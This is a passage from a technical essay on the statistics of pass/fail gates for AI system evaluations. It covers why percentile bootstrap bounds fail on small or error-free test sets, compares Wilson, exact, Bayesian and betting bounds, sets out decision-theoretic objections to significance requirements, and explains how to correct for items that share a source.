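Extra conditions on the raw score lower the power further. An organisation might require the bound to reach 0.80 and the score to reach 0.85, the value it assumed in planning. *Relevant significance?* (Senn, 2025) shows that a similar rule for clinical trials, which requires the estimate to be at least as large as the difference used in planning, lowers power from 80% to 50%. Adding test items does not fix this, because a system whose true score equals the required score falls below it about half the time on a test of any size.

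### What a 95% bound does not mean

The 95% confidence level describes how the procedure behaves over repeated samples, not how many of the systems that pass are good. Reading a pass as a 95% probability that the system is good enough is therefore a mistake. The design record makes a similar mistake when it describes a bound above the threshold as showing that "every plausible value" of the true mean exceeds it.

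The share of passing systems that are good depends on the mix of systems tested. Suppose 1,000 systems each take a 100-item test and need 87 right answers to pass. The good ones have a true score of 0.85 and pass 35% of the time, and the bad ones have a true score of 0.79 and pass 2.8% of the time. If 500 are good, about 174 good systems and 14 bad ones pass, so 93% of the systems that pass are good. If only 100 are good, about 35 good systems and 25 bad ones pass, and the share falls to 58%, even though alpha is the same.

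Medical researchers have long made the same mistake with p-values. In a famous early randomised trial, 4 of 55 treated patients died, compared with 14 of 52 in the control group. The trial report, quoted in slides from the Australian Clinical Trials Alliance (ACTA, 2026), gave the probability of the difference "occurring by chance" as less than one in a hundred. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment has no effect, not the probability that the treatment has no effect.

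A Bayesian calculation gives a probability that the system is good enough, but it needs a prior, a statement of how likely each true score was before the test. For right-or-wrong items, Bowyer and colleagues start from a prior that treats all true scores between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 87 right and 13 wrong answers, the updated distribution is Beta(88, 14), which gives a 95.7% probability that the true score is at least 0.80. This is close to one minus the p-value, which helps explain why people still mistake one minus the p-value for the probability that the system is good enough.

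The agreement disappears when there is real prior information. If similar systems have usually scored around 0.75, and the organisation gives that experience as much weight as 100 test items, the probability falls to about 65%. Whether past systems should count so heavily against a new one is a matter of judgement. The confidence bound doesn't require that judgement because it leaves the prior out, but it also doesn't give the probability that most people want.

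### The case against requiring significance

Some economists and statisticians object to the whole rule. They argue that an organisation that has to choose between using the system and not using it should pick the option with the higher expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant.

*The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) makes this argument for decisions about which treatments a health service should fund. The service has to choose one of the options, and keeping the old treatment is also a choice. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, a blog post on Claxton's paper, explains that the loss from a wrong choice is the same in either direction, so it doesn't matter which option is current practice. Rejecting a treatment with a positive but statistically insignificant net benefit therefore causes an avoidable loss on average.

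In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and colleagues (2023) apply the argument to prediction models, which are similar to the AI systems considered here. In their example, a prostate cancer model tested on 600 men would spare 9 in 100 a biopsy, after allowing for missed cancers, if doctors biopsied men with a risk of 10% or more. The benefit narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.058). With a risk cutoff of 5%, even a study of 250,000 patients would have little power to show a benefit. Vickers and colleagues conclude that requiring significance would delay useful models and lead to worse care overall. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* gives an example from a completed trial, in which shrinking the sample made the result lose significance but hardly changed the conclusion about adopting the treatment.

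In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, the econometrician Charles Manski (2026) objects that convention sets the chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment at 5% and the chance of wrongly rejecting a good one at 10% to 20%, with no justification for either figure or for the difference between them. The convention also ignores the size of the loss from a mistake, which is larger when one option is much better than the other.

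In an early trial of a COVID-19 treatment, 19 of 99 treated patients died, against 25 of 100 under standard care. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in death rates ran from 17.3 percentage points lower with treatment to 5.7 points higher. The researchers concluded that they had observed no benefit, but Manski regards the result as suggestive evidence in favour of the drug.

As an alternative, Manski recommends minimax regret. The regret of a decision rule is the probability that it makes the wrong choice multiplied by the size of the resulting loss. The decision-maker finds each rule's highest regret across all possible true states of the world and picks the rule for which it is lowest. In a trial comparing two treatments, this rule is usually close to choosing whichever did better on average, and the counterpart for a gate is the score rule.

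In the running example, suppose the loss from a wrong verdict is proportional to the distance between the true score and 0.80, in either direction. On 100 items, the score rule does worst on a system with a true score of about 0.765, which it passes 24% of the time, for an average loss of 0.8 points. A gate that requires 87 right answers does worst on a system at about 0.855, which it fails 60% of the time, for an average loss of 3.3 points. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the stricter gate's worst-case average loss is about four times as large.

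The same reasoning can also reduce sample sizes. Manski and Tetenov re-examined a melanoma trial whose designers had accepted a 17% chance of missing a five-point difference in survival, which is a regret of 0.85 points. Keeping regret at or below that level required 488 patients, whereas the trial had enrolled 1,939. In other cases the sample size increases. The method in *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* (Bader, Cossin and colleagues, 2018) adds patients until the next pair would cost more than its information is worth. For a telemedicine trial, this gave 328 patients, against 306 under the usual 5% level and 80% power.

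### Unequal costs and the burden of proof

The simplest defence of a strict gate is that a false pass harms applicants or patients, while a false fail mostly delays a product. This supports some margin above the threshold, but the usual confidence levels make sense only if a false pass is far worse than a false fail.

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, calculates how much worse a false approval must be than a false rejection to justify a given test level. If every false approval is equally harmful, however large the mistake, a 5% test is the best cautious choice when a false approval is 19 times as bad as a false rejection. If the harm grows with the size of the mistake, as it does in the regret calculation, a 5% test requires a ratio of 102 and a 1% test requires 970. A ratio of three gives a 34% test. By the same method, a ratio of ten gives a level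 of about 20%, which on 100 items means a cutoff of about 84 right answers. An organisation that demands 95% confidence is therefore either treating false approvals as about a hundred times as harmful as false rejections or relying on some other argument.

Such ratios can be reasonable in some settings. *For a proper use of frequentist inferential statistics in public health* gives the example of a metal detector that misses 20% of armed people, the same false-negative rate that researchers routinely accept. A similarly lopsided ratio might be justified for a system that checks prescriptions for fatal drug interactions but not for one that sorts incoming letters, so a single confidence level for both would be hard to defend.

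Another defence is that the newcomer should bear the burden of proof. Manski accepts that this may be reasonable when standard care is known to work well, but not in early 2020, when doctors had no good standard treatment for COVID-19. The same condition applies to AI systems. If experienced loan officers already decide 90% of cases correctly, it is sensible to require proof from a new system. But if they decide only 75% correctly, rejecting a system that scores 0.87 for lack of proof leaves the worse process in place. A fixed threshold does not show which situation the organisation is in, so the organisation also needs to measure its current process, preferably on the same items.

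### When the decision can wait

Claxton's argument depends on having to decide now. Vickers and colleagues point out that a doctor with a patient in the clinic cannot wait for another study. But an organisation that is unsure whether to pass an AI system can usually grade more items before it decides.

*When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) models a decision-maker who can adopt a policy, reject it or pay for a further study. Under minimax regret, the best rule is to adopt on strongly positive evidence, reject on strongly negative evidence and collect more data in between. The width of the middle range depends on the cost and precision of the further study. If more data is prohibitively expensive, the range disappears and the best rule is again Manski's, which is to follow the average. If data is cheap, deciding at once is worthwhile only when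 the evidence is strong.

This is a better justification for a lower bound than convention is, since another 100 graded items often cost little compared with launching a bad system. But it justifies a gate with three outcomes: pass, fail, or test further if the system's interval contains the threshold and the extra items are worth their cost. The model leaves out the benefits lost while waiting, an omission Epanomeritakis and Viviano consider acceptable only when the delay is short compared with the life of the policy. It also assumes that the organisation plans the follow-up study in advance, rather than adding items until the bound clears the threshold.

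Further evidence is not always worth its cost. Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied their rule to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout for each. With follow-up studies costing $500,000 each, only three of the 42 warranted more research under the rule.

### Developers who know more than the gatekeeper

The regret calculation assumes that the true score doesn't depend on how strict the gate is. In practice, a developer chooses whether to submit a system, often knows more about its quality than the gatekeeper does, and profits from approval even if the system is bad. A lenient gate may therefore attract more bad systems.

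*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) derives a confidence level from the developer's incentives. Suppose a trial costs the developer c and approval is worth b. A developer who knows that a product is bad will run the trial only if the product's chance of approval exceeds c/b. If the regulator commits to a test with alpha equal to c/b, developers gain nothing by submitting bad products, but good products are still worth submitting because they pass more often. Because the test works by discouraging bad proposals, its level should depend on the developer's costs and profits.

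For an average late-stage drug trial, Tetenov estimates c at $119 million and b at $802 million, which gives an alpha of about 15%. The 2017 lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* give an alpha of 2.7% for drugs in the top tenth by sales. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* proposes a stricter level, roughly the trial's cost divided by four times the revenue.

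Testing an AI system usually costs far less than a drug trial. Suppose a vendor spends $20,000 on grading 100 items and approval is worth $2 million, so the test costs 1% of the value of approval. If alpha is 5%, a vendor whose system is just short of the threshold can expect to earn close to $100,000 from the test, and so has a financial incentive to take it. By Tetenov's argument, the conventional 5% is too lenient for this vendor, although it is too strict for the average drug.

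A very low alpha may also deter developers of good systems from applying. Hossain and colleagues count these missing applicants as errors, along with good products that fail the test. In their model, developers also choose how many samples to collect, and those who know their product is below the standard collect as few as the rules allow, which gives a gatekeeper reason to set a minimum test size as well as a confidence level. Using data on three categories of drugs, they found that an alpha of 5% fits the median revenue in those markets reasonably well.

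The deterrent also depends on the developer paying for each attempt. Tetenov shows that if the maker of a bad product expects to lose money on one trial, it also expects to lose money on many, provided that it pays the full cost of each. An internal team that can resubmit a system to its own risk department for free has no such reason to hold back, however low the alpha.

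## Small test sets: how the bootstrap bound fails and what can replace it

A percentile bootstrap gate with a nominal 5% error rate has an actual rate of 8% on the 100-item test, and the rate can be much higher on shorter tests or when the system makes very few errors. When a system makes no errors, the bootstrap bound equals the score, so the gate offers no more protection than the raw score rule.

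### Errors that are missing from the sample

A bootstrap resample can contain only items that the evaluator has already scored. If a system answers 20 of 20 items correctly, every resample consists of 20 correct answers and scores 1.0. The lower bound is therefore 1.0 at any confidence level, and drawing more resamples does not change it.

The bootstrap lower bound of 1.0 for 20 correct answers out of 20 is far too high. A system with a true score of 0.95 gets all 20 right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the bootstrap bound then lets it pass any threshold, even 0.99. The exact binomial bound for 20 of 20 is 0.861, because a system with a true score of 0.861 would get all 20 right only 5% of the time.

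Larger test sets have the same problem with rarer errors. A fault that affects one case in 100 is absent from a 100-item test about 37% of the time. If the system makes no other errors, the bootstrap lower bound on accuracy is then 1. Observing a single error only partly fixes this. With 19 of 20 items correct, the percentile bootstrap bound is 0.85, while the exact bound is 0.784.

Anglin measured the effect in simulations of text classifiers. At a true score of 0.95, two-sided 95% percentile intervals contained the true score in only 66% of 20-item samples and 38% of 10-item samples. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from perfect scores, since a system at 0.95 gets every item right in 36% of 20-item samples and 60% of 10-item samples. Most of the intervals that missed had a lower end above the true score, which is the error that produces a false pass.

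The same defect does no harm when a system gets 0 of 20 right, because its lower bound is 0 and it fails any threshold above 0. But thresholds in regulated work are usually high, and systems that come close to them make few errors.

### An audit gate that could not fail

Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, describe a gate where this case arose. They changed the internal activations of language models to correct wrong choices between calling an external tool, asking for more information, answering directly and declining. Such an intervention can also spoil decisions that were right before. Their gate had ten conditions, fixed before the final evaluation. One required the bootstrap 95% upper bound on the share of spoiled decisions to be at most 5%.

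On Qwen3-8B, the intervention spoiled none of 211 previously correct decisions, so no resample contained a spoiled decision and the bootstrap upper bound was 0. The exact upper bound is 1.41%. That is also below the 5% limit, so using it would not have changed the verdict. Qwen3-8B was the only one of three models to pass the gate. Li and Li acknowledge that the gate's condition on spoiled decisions cannot fail when none are observed, however small the sample. They advise anyone writing such a gate now to specify in advance a bound that stays informative when errors are rare.

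Even the exact bound is too optimistic here because it counts all 211 decisions, and the intervention could have changed only the 6 on which a detector fired. For 0 spoiled out of 6, the exact upper bound is 39%, while the bootstrap bound is still 0. Li and Li calculate that showing a spoilage rate of at most 5% among the affected decisions requires at least 59 such decisions if none is spoiled, 93 if one is, 124 if two are, or 153 if three are. The three models had 6, 50 and 11 affected decisions, so none of them would have passed a gate with this requirement.

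The bootstrap was more useful in conditions where the data contained both successes and failures. The gate also required the 95% interval for the share of changed decisions that ended on the right action to lie entirely above 50%. Qwen3-4B ended on the right action in 37 of 64 changed decisions (58%), with an interval from 46% to 70%, so it failed the gate.

### Simulated tests of 3 to 100 items

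Bowyer and colleagues studied small tests more systematically. They drew 100 true scores uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then simulated 200 tests per score at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for 80,000 tests in all. For each test they computed several kinds of interval at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, using 10,000 resamples for the bootstrap, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score.

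The normal and percentile bootstrap intervals fell well short of their stated coverage. Even with 100 items, the 95% normal interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval came close to the stated level at every test-set size, and the exact interval was wider than necessary. At the same actual coverage, the normal and bootstrap intervals were also wider than the Wilson interval, so running the bootstrap at 98% to try to get 95% coverage gives a wider interval than using Wilson.

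The same weakness appeared on real results. On a 15-question mathematics competition, some models had bootstrap intervals of zero width.

Averaging over true scores limits how far these results apply to a gate. Only a fifth of the simulated systems had a true score above 0.80, so a method's excess coverage in the middle of the scale can hide a shortfall near the top. The averaging also favours the Bayesian interval, which assumes beforehand that all true scores are equally likely. When the simulation draws true scores that way, a 95% Bayesian interval is guaranteed to have 95% average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also drew true scores from other distributions. The Bayesian intervals became too wide on small tests, but the problem faded quickly as the tests grew. Results were similar when the true score was fixed at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95.

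The simulations also count misses at both ends of the interval, whereas a gate uses only the lower end. Anglin's lowest coverage for the Wilson interval was 0.89, for 11 items and a true score of 0.95. Those misses come from samples with nine or fewer right answers, where the interval's upper end falls below 0.95, so they cannot cause a false pass. The percentile bootstrap misses mostly at the lower end, where a miss can cause a false pass. Two methods with the same two-sided coverage can therefore differ greatly in how many bad systems they let through.

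### Three bounds for right-or-wrong items

Let k be the number of right answers out of n, let s = k/n be the score, and let z = 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound.

**Wilson.** The normal formula computes the standard error at the observed score. The Wilson bound computes it at each candidate true score p, and finds the p that lies exactly z of its own standard errors below s. Solving that equation gives

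L = ( s + z²/2n − z√( s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

For a gate with threshold τ, this means the system passes if s is at least τ + z√(τ(1 − τ)/n). On 100 items with a threshold of 0.80, the cutoff is 0.80 + 1.645 × 0.04 = 0.866, so the system needs at least 87 right answers.

**Exact, or Clopper-Pearson.** This is the lowest true score that an exact binomial test cannot reject, the bound of about 0.801 in the running example. It solves

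P(k or more right answers out of n, given p) = α,

and its value is the α quantile of the Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. If every answer is right, it simplifies to α^(1/n). For independent items, the bound lies at or below the true score in at least 95% of samples, whatever the true score is.

**Beta posterior.** With the same uniform prior as before, the bound is the α quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). For a perfect score, this is α^(1/(n + 1)). This bound corresponds to adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the data, whereas the exact lower bound corresponds to adding only the wrong one.

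Anglin's pseudo-count bootstrap applies the same idea to resampling. The evaluator adds one right and one wrong answer to the data and runs the percentile bootstrap on the n + 2 items. Even if the system answered every real item correctly, the resamples can then include an error. In Anglin's simulations, this gave 95% intervals at least 95% coverage at every sample size and true score tested. When two of each were added instead, coverage sometimes fell to 25% on small tests with high true scores, because the upper end of the interval was too low.

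What matters for a gate is how often a system exactly at the threshold passes. The binomial formula gives these figures for a nominal 5%:

| Test | Percentile | Normal formula | Wilson | Exact | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items, threshold 0.80 | 21% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 20 items, threshold 0.95 | 36% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 items, threshold 0.80 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
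| 100 items, threshold 0.95 | 11.8% | 11.8% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

The pseudo-count bootstrap has the same error rates as Wilson in all four rows. The percentile bootstrap does worst in the first row because 18 right answers out of 20 give it a bound of exactly 0.80, which counts as a pass. With the exact bound, a system passes only if it gets all 20 right.

In the second row, three of the methods never pass any system. This is correct, because 20 items cannot give 95% confidence that the true score is at least 0.95.

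The exact bound keeps its guarantee by failing more systems that should pass. On 20 items with a threshold of 0.80, a system with a true score of 0.95 passes 36% of the time if it needs 20 right answers and 74% of the time if it needs 19. The false-pass rate is at most 1.2% with the first cutoff and 6.9% with the second, and no cutoff gives exactly 5%. An organisation that finds 1.2% too strict can set alpha at 7% in its policy and use the exact bound at that level. This is more transparent than reaching the same cutoff through a method with a nominal rate of 5% and an actual rate of 6.9%.

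For ordinary right-or-wrong items, there is little reason to prefer a bootstrap to the exact bound. The exact bound needs no random seed, takes one line of code, and has at least its stated coverage on tests of any size, as long as the items are independent.

### The smallest test that can clear a threshold

A system whose true score equals the threshold τ gets n right answers in a row with probability τⁿ. If a gate passes systems with perfect scores and promises a false-pass rate of at most 5%, τⁿ must be at most 0.05, so

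n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(τ).

If a system answers all n test items correctly, no lower bound with guaranteed 95% coverage, exact or otherwise, can be higher than 0.05^(1/n). For a threshold of 0.80, this limit reaches the threshold at n = 13.4, so the shortest usable test has 14 items. For high thresholds, the minimum number of items is roughly three divided by the error rate that the threshold allows.

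Each error the system makes raises the requirement:

| Threshold | No errors | One error | Two errors | Three errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 14 | 22 | 30 | 37 |
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |

At 99% confidence, the error-free minimums are 21, 44, 90 and 459.

These are the smallest sizes at which a system can pass, and a good system may still fail at them. On 59 items with a threshold of 0.95, a system with a true score of 0.99 makes at least one error, and so fails, 45% of the time. An organisation that wants a good chance of passing a good system needs many more items.

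A percentile bootstrap gate sets no minimum test set size, since one item answered correctly gives a bound of 1.0. The Wilson bound sets a minimum, but it is slightly too low. The bound can clear 0.80 with 11 correct answers out of 11 and 0.95 with 52 out of 52, and systems whose true accuracy is exactly at those thresholds do this 8.6% and 6.9% of the time. The Beta posterior's minimum is one item below the exact minimum at each threshold.

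Readers can also use the table to check a draft policy. If a policy combines a 0.95 threshold, 95% confidence and a 50-item test, no system can pass with a valid bound, and any system that does pass has done so because the bound is faulty.

### Scores with partial credit

Unlike the binomial formulas, the bootstrap applies to items that can score 0.75 or 0.25, but it still can't account for scores missing from the sample. If a grader gives each of 100 answers 0.87, every resample averages 0.87 and the lower bound is 0.87, even though the system may occasionally give an answer worth 0 that did not come up in the test.

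Bounds that need only the knowledge that every score lies between 0 and 1 avoid this problem. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

L = s − √( ln(1/α) / 2n ).

With 100 items and α = 0.05, the margin is 0.122, so a score of 0.87 has a lower bound of 0.748. A system therefore needs an average of 0.923 to pass a threshold of 0.80. The formula allows for the largest possible spread in scores, even when the observed spread is small.

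Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed a sharper approach in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). To test whether the true score could be as low as m, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each item that its score will be above m. After an item with score xᵢ, the money is multiplied by 1 + λᵢ(xᵢ − m), where λᵢ is the size of the bet. The total after n items is

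W(m) = (1 + λ₁(x₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(x₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(xₙ − m)).

If the true score is m, the game is fair and the gambler's expected total is one unit. The chance of ending with 20 units or more is then at most 1 in 20, so the test can reject m at the 5% level if W(m) reaches 20. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) defines the general interval in the same way, as all m for which the money stays below 1/α. For a lower bound, the gambler bets only on high scores, and L is the lowest m that the test does not reject.

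The bet on an item may depend on earlier items but not on the item itself, and it must be small enough that the gambler cannot go into debt, so λᵢ is at most 1/m. Any betting strategy within those limits gives a valid bound, but a good strategy gives a higher one. A simple strategy fixes the bets in advance at λ = (p₁ − m)/(m(1 − m)), where p₁ is the score expected of the system. For m = 0.80 and p₁ = 0.90, λ is 0.625. A right answer then multiplies the money by 1.125, a wrong one halves it, and an answer scored 0.75 multiplies it by 0.969.

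With 87 right answers and 13 wrong ones, the gambler ends with about 3.4 units, short of 20, so the system fails. It would need 90 right answers to pass.

This is how all the bounds compare at 95% confidence on the running example and on a perfect 20-item test:

| Method | Lower bound | 87 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | α quantile of resampled scores | 0.81 | 1.00 |
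| Normal formula | s − z√(s(1 − s)/n) | 0.815 | 1.00 |
| Wilson | formula above | 0.805 | 0.881 |
| Pseudo-count bootstrap | α quantile after adding one right, one wrong | 0.804 | 0.864 |
| Beta posterior | α quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) | 0.803 | 0.867 |
| Exact | α quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1) | 0.801 | 0.861 |
| Betting, fixed bets with p₁ = 0.90 | lowest m with W(m) < 1/α | 0.766 | 0.775 |
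| Hoeffding | s − √(ln(1/α)/2n) | 0.748 | 0.726 |

The system with 87 right answers passes at 0.80 by every method except the last two, which are at a disadvantage on right-or-wrong items because they don't use the fact that each score is either 0 or 1. The choice of bets also matters. Fixed bets that suited the data perfectly would give a lower bound of 0.774 for 87 of 100 and match the exact bound for 20 of 20, but nobody can know those bets beforehand.

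Betting helps more when partial-credit scores vary little. For the 100 answers that each earned 0.87, the Hoeffding bound is still 0.748, but the same fixed bets give 0.816 and the system passes. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas compared a more refined version, which adapts its bets as the scores come in, with older bounds of this type and found it much tighter even on small samples. If the bets adapt, the bound depends on the order of the items, so an organisation has to fix that order in advance, just as it fixes the seed of a bootstrap.

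Very short tests remain a problem for any method with a guarantee. For the earlier example of ten partial-credit scores averaging 0.85, the percentile bound is 0.725, the fixed-bet bound is 0.56, and the Hoeffding bound is 0.46. Much of the gap between the percentile bound and the other two exists because ten answers provide little evidence about rare, very bad ones.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) found the same trade-off in simulations where each item was attempted several times. The bootstrap fell detectably short of 95% coverage in 41 of 135 settings, mostly on 32-item tests or when the score was the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds. The paper's own regions, which guarantee 95% coverage even in small samples, were very cautious. They missed the true value in at most 0.2% of samples,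 when 5% was allowed.

An evaluator who needs a guarantee with narrower margins can decide before the test to convert partial credit into a right-or-wrong score, for example by counting an answer as acceptable if it earns at least 0.75. The exact bound then applies, but to the share of acceptable answers rather than the average score, so the passing threshold must be set for that share.

### F1 on few relevant items

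The bootstrap has the same problem with F1 when positive cases are rare. Anglin simulated classifiers for texts, 10% of which were positive. On samples of 30 to 100 texts, 95% percentile intervals for F1 rarely reached 90% coverage, and with 100 to 300 texts they often fell short of 95%. Adding one imaginary case to each of the counts of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives almost always brought coverage up to 95%.

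Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true value less often than their confidence level implied, and they recommend a Bayesian alternative. The evaluator adds one to each of the four counts and uses the totals as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The evaluator then draws thousands of sets of four probabilities from this distribution, calculates F1 for each set and takes the 5% quantile as the lower bound.

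For the fraud example with 14 frauds caught, 6 missed and 7 false alarms, the Bayesian lower bound is 0.52, compared with about 0.53 for the bootstrap. The two are close because the data contain plenty of errors of both kinds. If instead only five of the 100 transactions are fraudulent, and the system catches all five with no false alarms, F1 and the bootstrap bound are both 1.0. The Bayesian bound is 0.65, which is more sensible given only five frauds.

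### Refined bootstraps on ten items

In theory, the error of BCa and bootstrap-t bounds shrinks faster as the test set grows, but neither method gives a useful bound when a system scores 10 out of 10. Every resampled score is 1.0, and BCa just picks a different quantile of those scores, so it can only return 1.0. Its acceleration term is also undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. Bootstrap-t divides by a standard error of zero in every resample.

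With one wrong answer, BCa can come close to the exact bound. For 9 correct answers out of 10, the percentile bound is 0.70 and the exact bound is 0.606. BCa gives 0.60 if the software counts half of the ties and 0.40 if it ignores them. Bootstrap-t still fails on the resamples that leave out the wrong answer.

BCa is therefore weakest on perfect scores, which are also the results most likely to pass. A system with a true score of exactly 0.80 gets 10 of 10 about 11% of the time and would pass a BCa gate each time. After ten right answers out of ten, a bound with guaranteed 95% coverage can be at most 0.741, so no system should pass a 0.80 threshold on ten items. In Anglin's simulations, two-sided BCa intervals still had coverage problems with fewer than 50 items at a true score of 0.90, and with fewer than 75 items at 0.95.

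*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of simulations, which covered right-or-wrong scores, continuous scores and five-point ratings and included samples from real benchmark results. It tested six kinds of bootstrap, including percentile, BCa and bootstrap-t, and the intervals were too narrow in nearly every case. The exception was the smooth bootstrap, which reached its stated coverage on continuous scores and ratings but became overly conservative as the samples grew. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. The accompanying software, evalstats, uses the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong items and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That cutoff is just above the 14-item minimum for a threshold of 0.80 but far too low for a threshold of 0.95.

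André and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion about the bootstrap in medical imaging. Across their tasks and scores, the percentile bootstrap was the most robust method, and the advantage that some formula-based methods had on very small samples quickly disappeared. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because they compared whole intervals, not just the lower end, and included many scores that have no exact formula. A method that works reasonably well for all of those scores is valuable, but a gate on accuracy doesn't need that versatility because it can use the exact bound. For F1 and other complicated scores, the percentile bootstrap is a reasonable starting point once the test contains a good number of errors of each relevant kind, but it is unsafe when one of those kinds is missing from the sample.

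## Related items and repeated runs

All the bounds so far, including the exact one, assume that test items are independent, but in many test sets they are not. An evaluator who needs 100 questions about loan files often takes ten files and writes ten questions about each, because reading a new file takes more work than writing another question. Those 100 questions provide less information about the system than questions on 100 separate files would.

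### What a shared source costs

Suppose a test asks ten questions about each of ten files, and one file is a poor scan. The system will probably get several of that file's questions wrong. Another ten files might include no poor scans or three, so the score depends heavily on which files the evaluator picked, and writing more questions about the same files does not change that. The 100 questions give as much information as 100 independent questions if the choice of file makes no difference, but only as much as ten if the system always gets either every question about a file right or every one wrong.

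A group of items that share a source is a cluster. The intraclass correlation, ρ, places a test between these two extremes. It is the share of the variance in item scores that comes from differences between clusters:

ρ = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within).

The intracluster correlation ρ is also the correlation between the scores of two items from the same cluster. With a true score of 0.87 and ρ = 0.3, a system that gets one question about a document wrong has a 39% chance of getting another question about it wrong, compared with 13% if the scores were independent.

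The average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. In clusters of m items, each item also has m − 1 companions, and each of them contributes an extra covariance of ρσ². The variance of the average becomes

(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, which Leslie Kish proposed in 1965 for surveys that sample whole neighbourhoods. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

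Suppose the 100 items in the running example are 20 documents with five questions each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 100 items give about as much information as 45 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.034 to 0.050, and the 95% bound from the normal formula drops from about 0.81 to 0.79, so the system now fails. With ten documents with ten questions each, the design effect is 3.7 and the bound is 0.76.

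If the organisation ignores the clusters and passes any system with at least 87 right answers, a system with a true accuracy of exactly 0.80 passes about 13% of the time, compared with 4.7% if the items were independent.

Putting the effective sample size into a binomial formula is an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls it a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary between clusters. Anglin found that the approximation works well if the evaluator also corrects for the small number of clusters by multiplying the effective sample size by (z/t)², where t comes from Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. For the 20 documents, this correction reduces the effective sample size from 45 to 41 and gives a Wilson bound of 0.76.

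Design effects vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, generates an average of about 45 questions from each rule. Its intraclass correlation is about 0.90, so thousands of questions give only as much information as 127 to 133 independent ones. Accounting for this correlation widens the margin of error at 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 points. Even a tiny correlation matters when clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the differences between pairs of models on a test with about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. The median correlation was 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88.

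Adding documents therefore helps more than adding questions. However many questions the evaluator writes, C clusters never provide more information than C/ρ independent items, which is 67 for 20 documents with ρ = 0.3. In Anglin's example of 400 texts with a score of 0.90 and ρ = 0.1, the margin of error is 4.3 points if each person wrote ten texts and 9.3 points if each wrote 50. Sample sizes from a power calculation also need to be multiplied by the design effect. With ρ = 0.3, the 180 independent items that give a system at 0.87 an 80% chance of passing become about 400 items, or 80 documents with five questions each.

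### Resampling whole documents

In practice, nobody knows ρ in advance, but the test results contain an estimate of it. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of items in the same cluster:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄),

where s_{i,c} is the score of item i in cluster c. If items in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

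Suppose the 13 errors in the running example fall in seven of the 20 documents, with one error in each of four documents and two, three and four errors in the other three. The formula gives a standard error of 0.0495 and a bound of 0.79, close to the result with ρ = 0.3.

In results from Anthropic models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one for DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 1.88 times as large for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.10 times as large for RACE-H, a reading-comprehension test with about three questions per passage.

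The bootstrap version is the cluster bootstrap. It resamples sources instead of items:

1. Group the n items by source. Call the number of sources C.
2. Draw C sources at random, putting each one back before the next draw.
3. Take every item from each source drawn. If a source comes up twice, include all its items twice.
4. Compute the score on these items.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, sort the scores and read off the α quantile.

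When the evaluator resamples the 20 documents above as whole units, 7.5% of the resamples score below 0.80, compared with 1.7% when the evaluator resamples single items. The cluster bootstrap bound is 0.78, three points below the ordinary percentile bound, and the system fails.

If the sources have different numbers of items, the size of the resample varies, so the evaluator has to divide by the number of items drawn. *MisleadQA* (2026) does this with 489 clusters, weighting each item by the number of times its cluster was drawn. It also has a written rule for resamples in which a score is undefined, though none occurred in its main comparisons.

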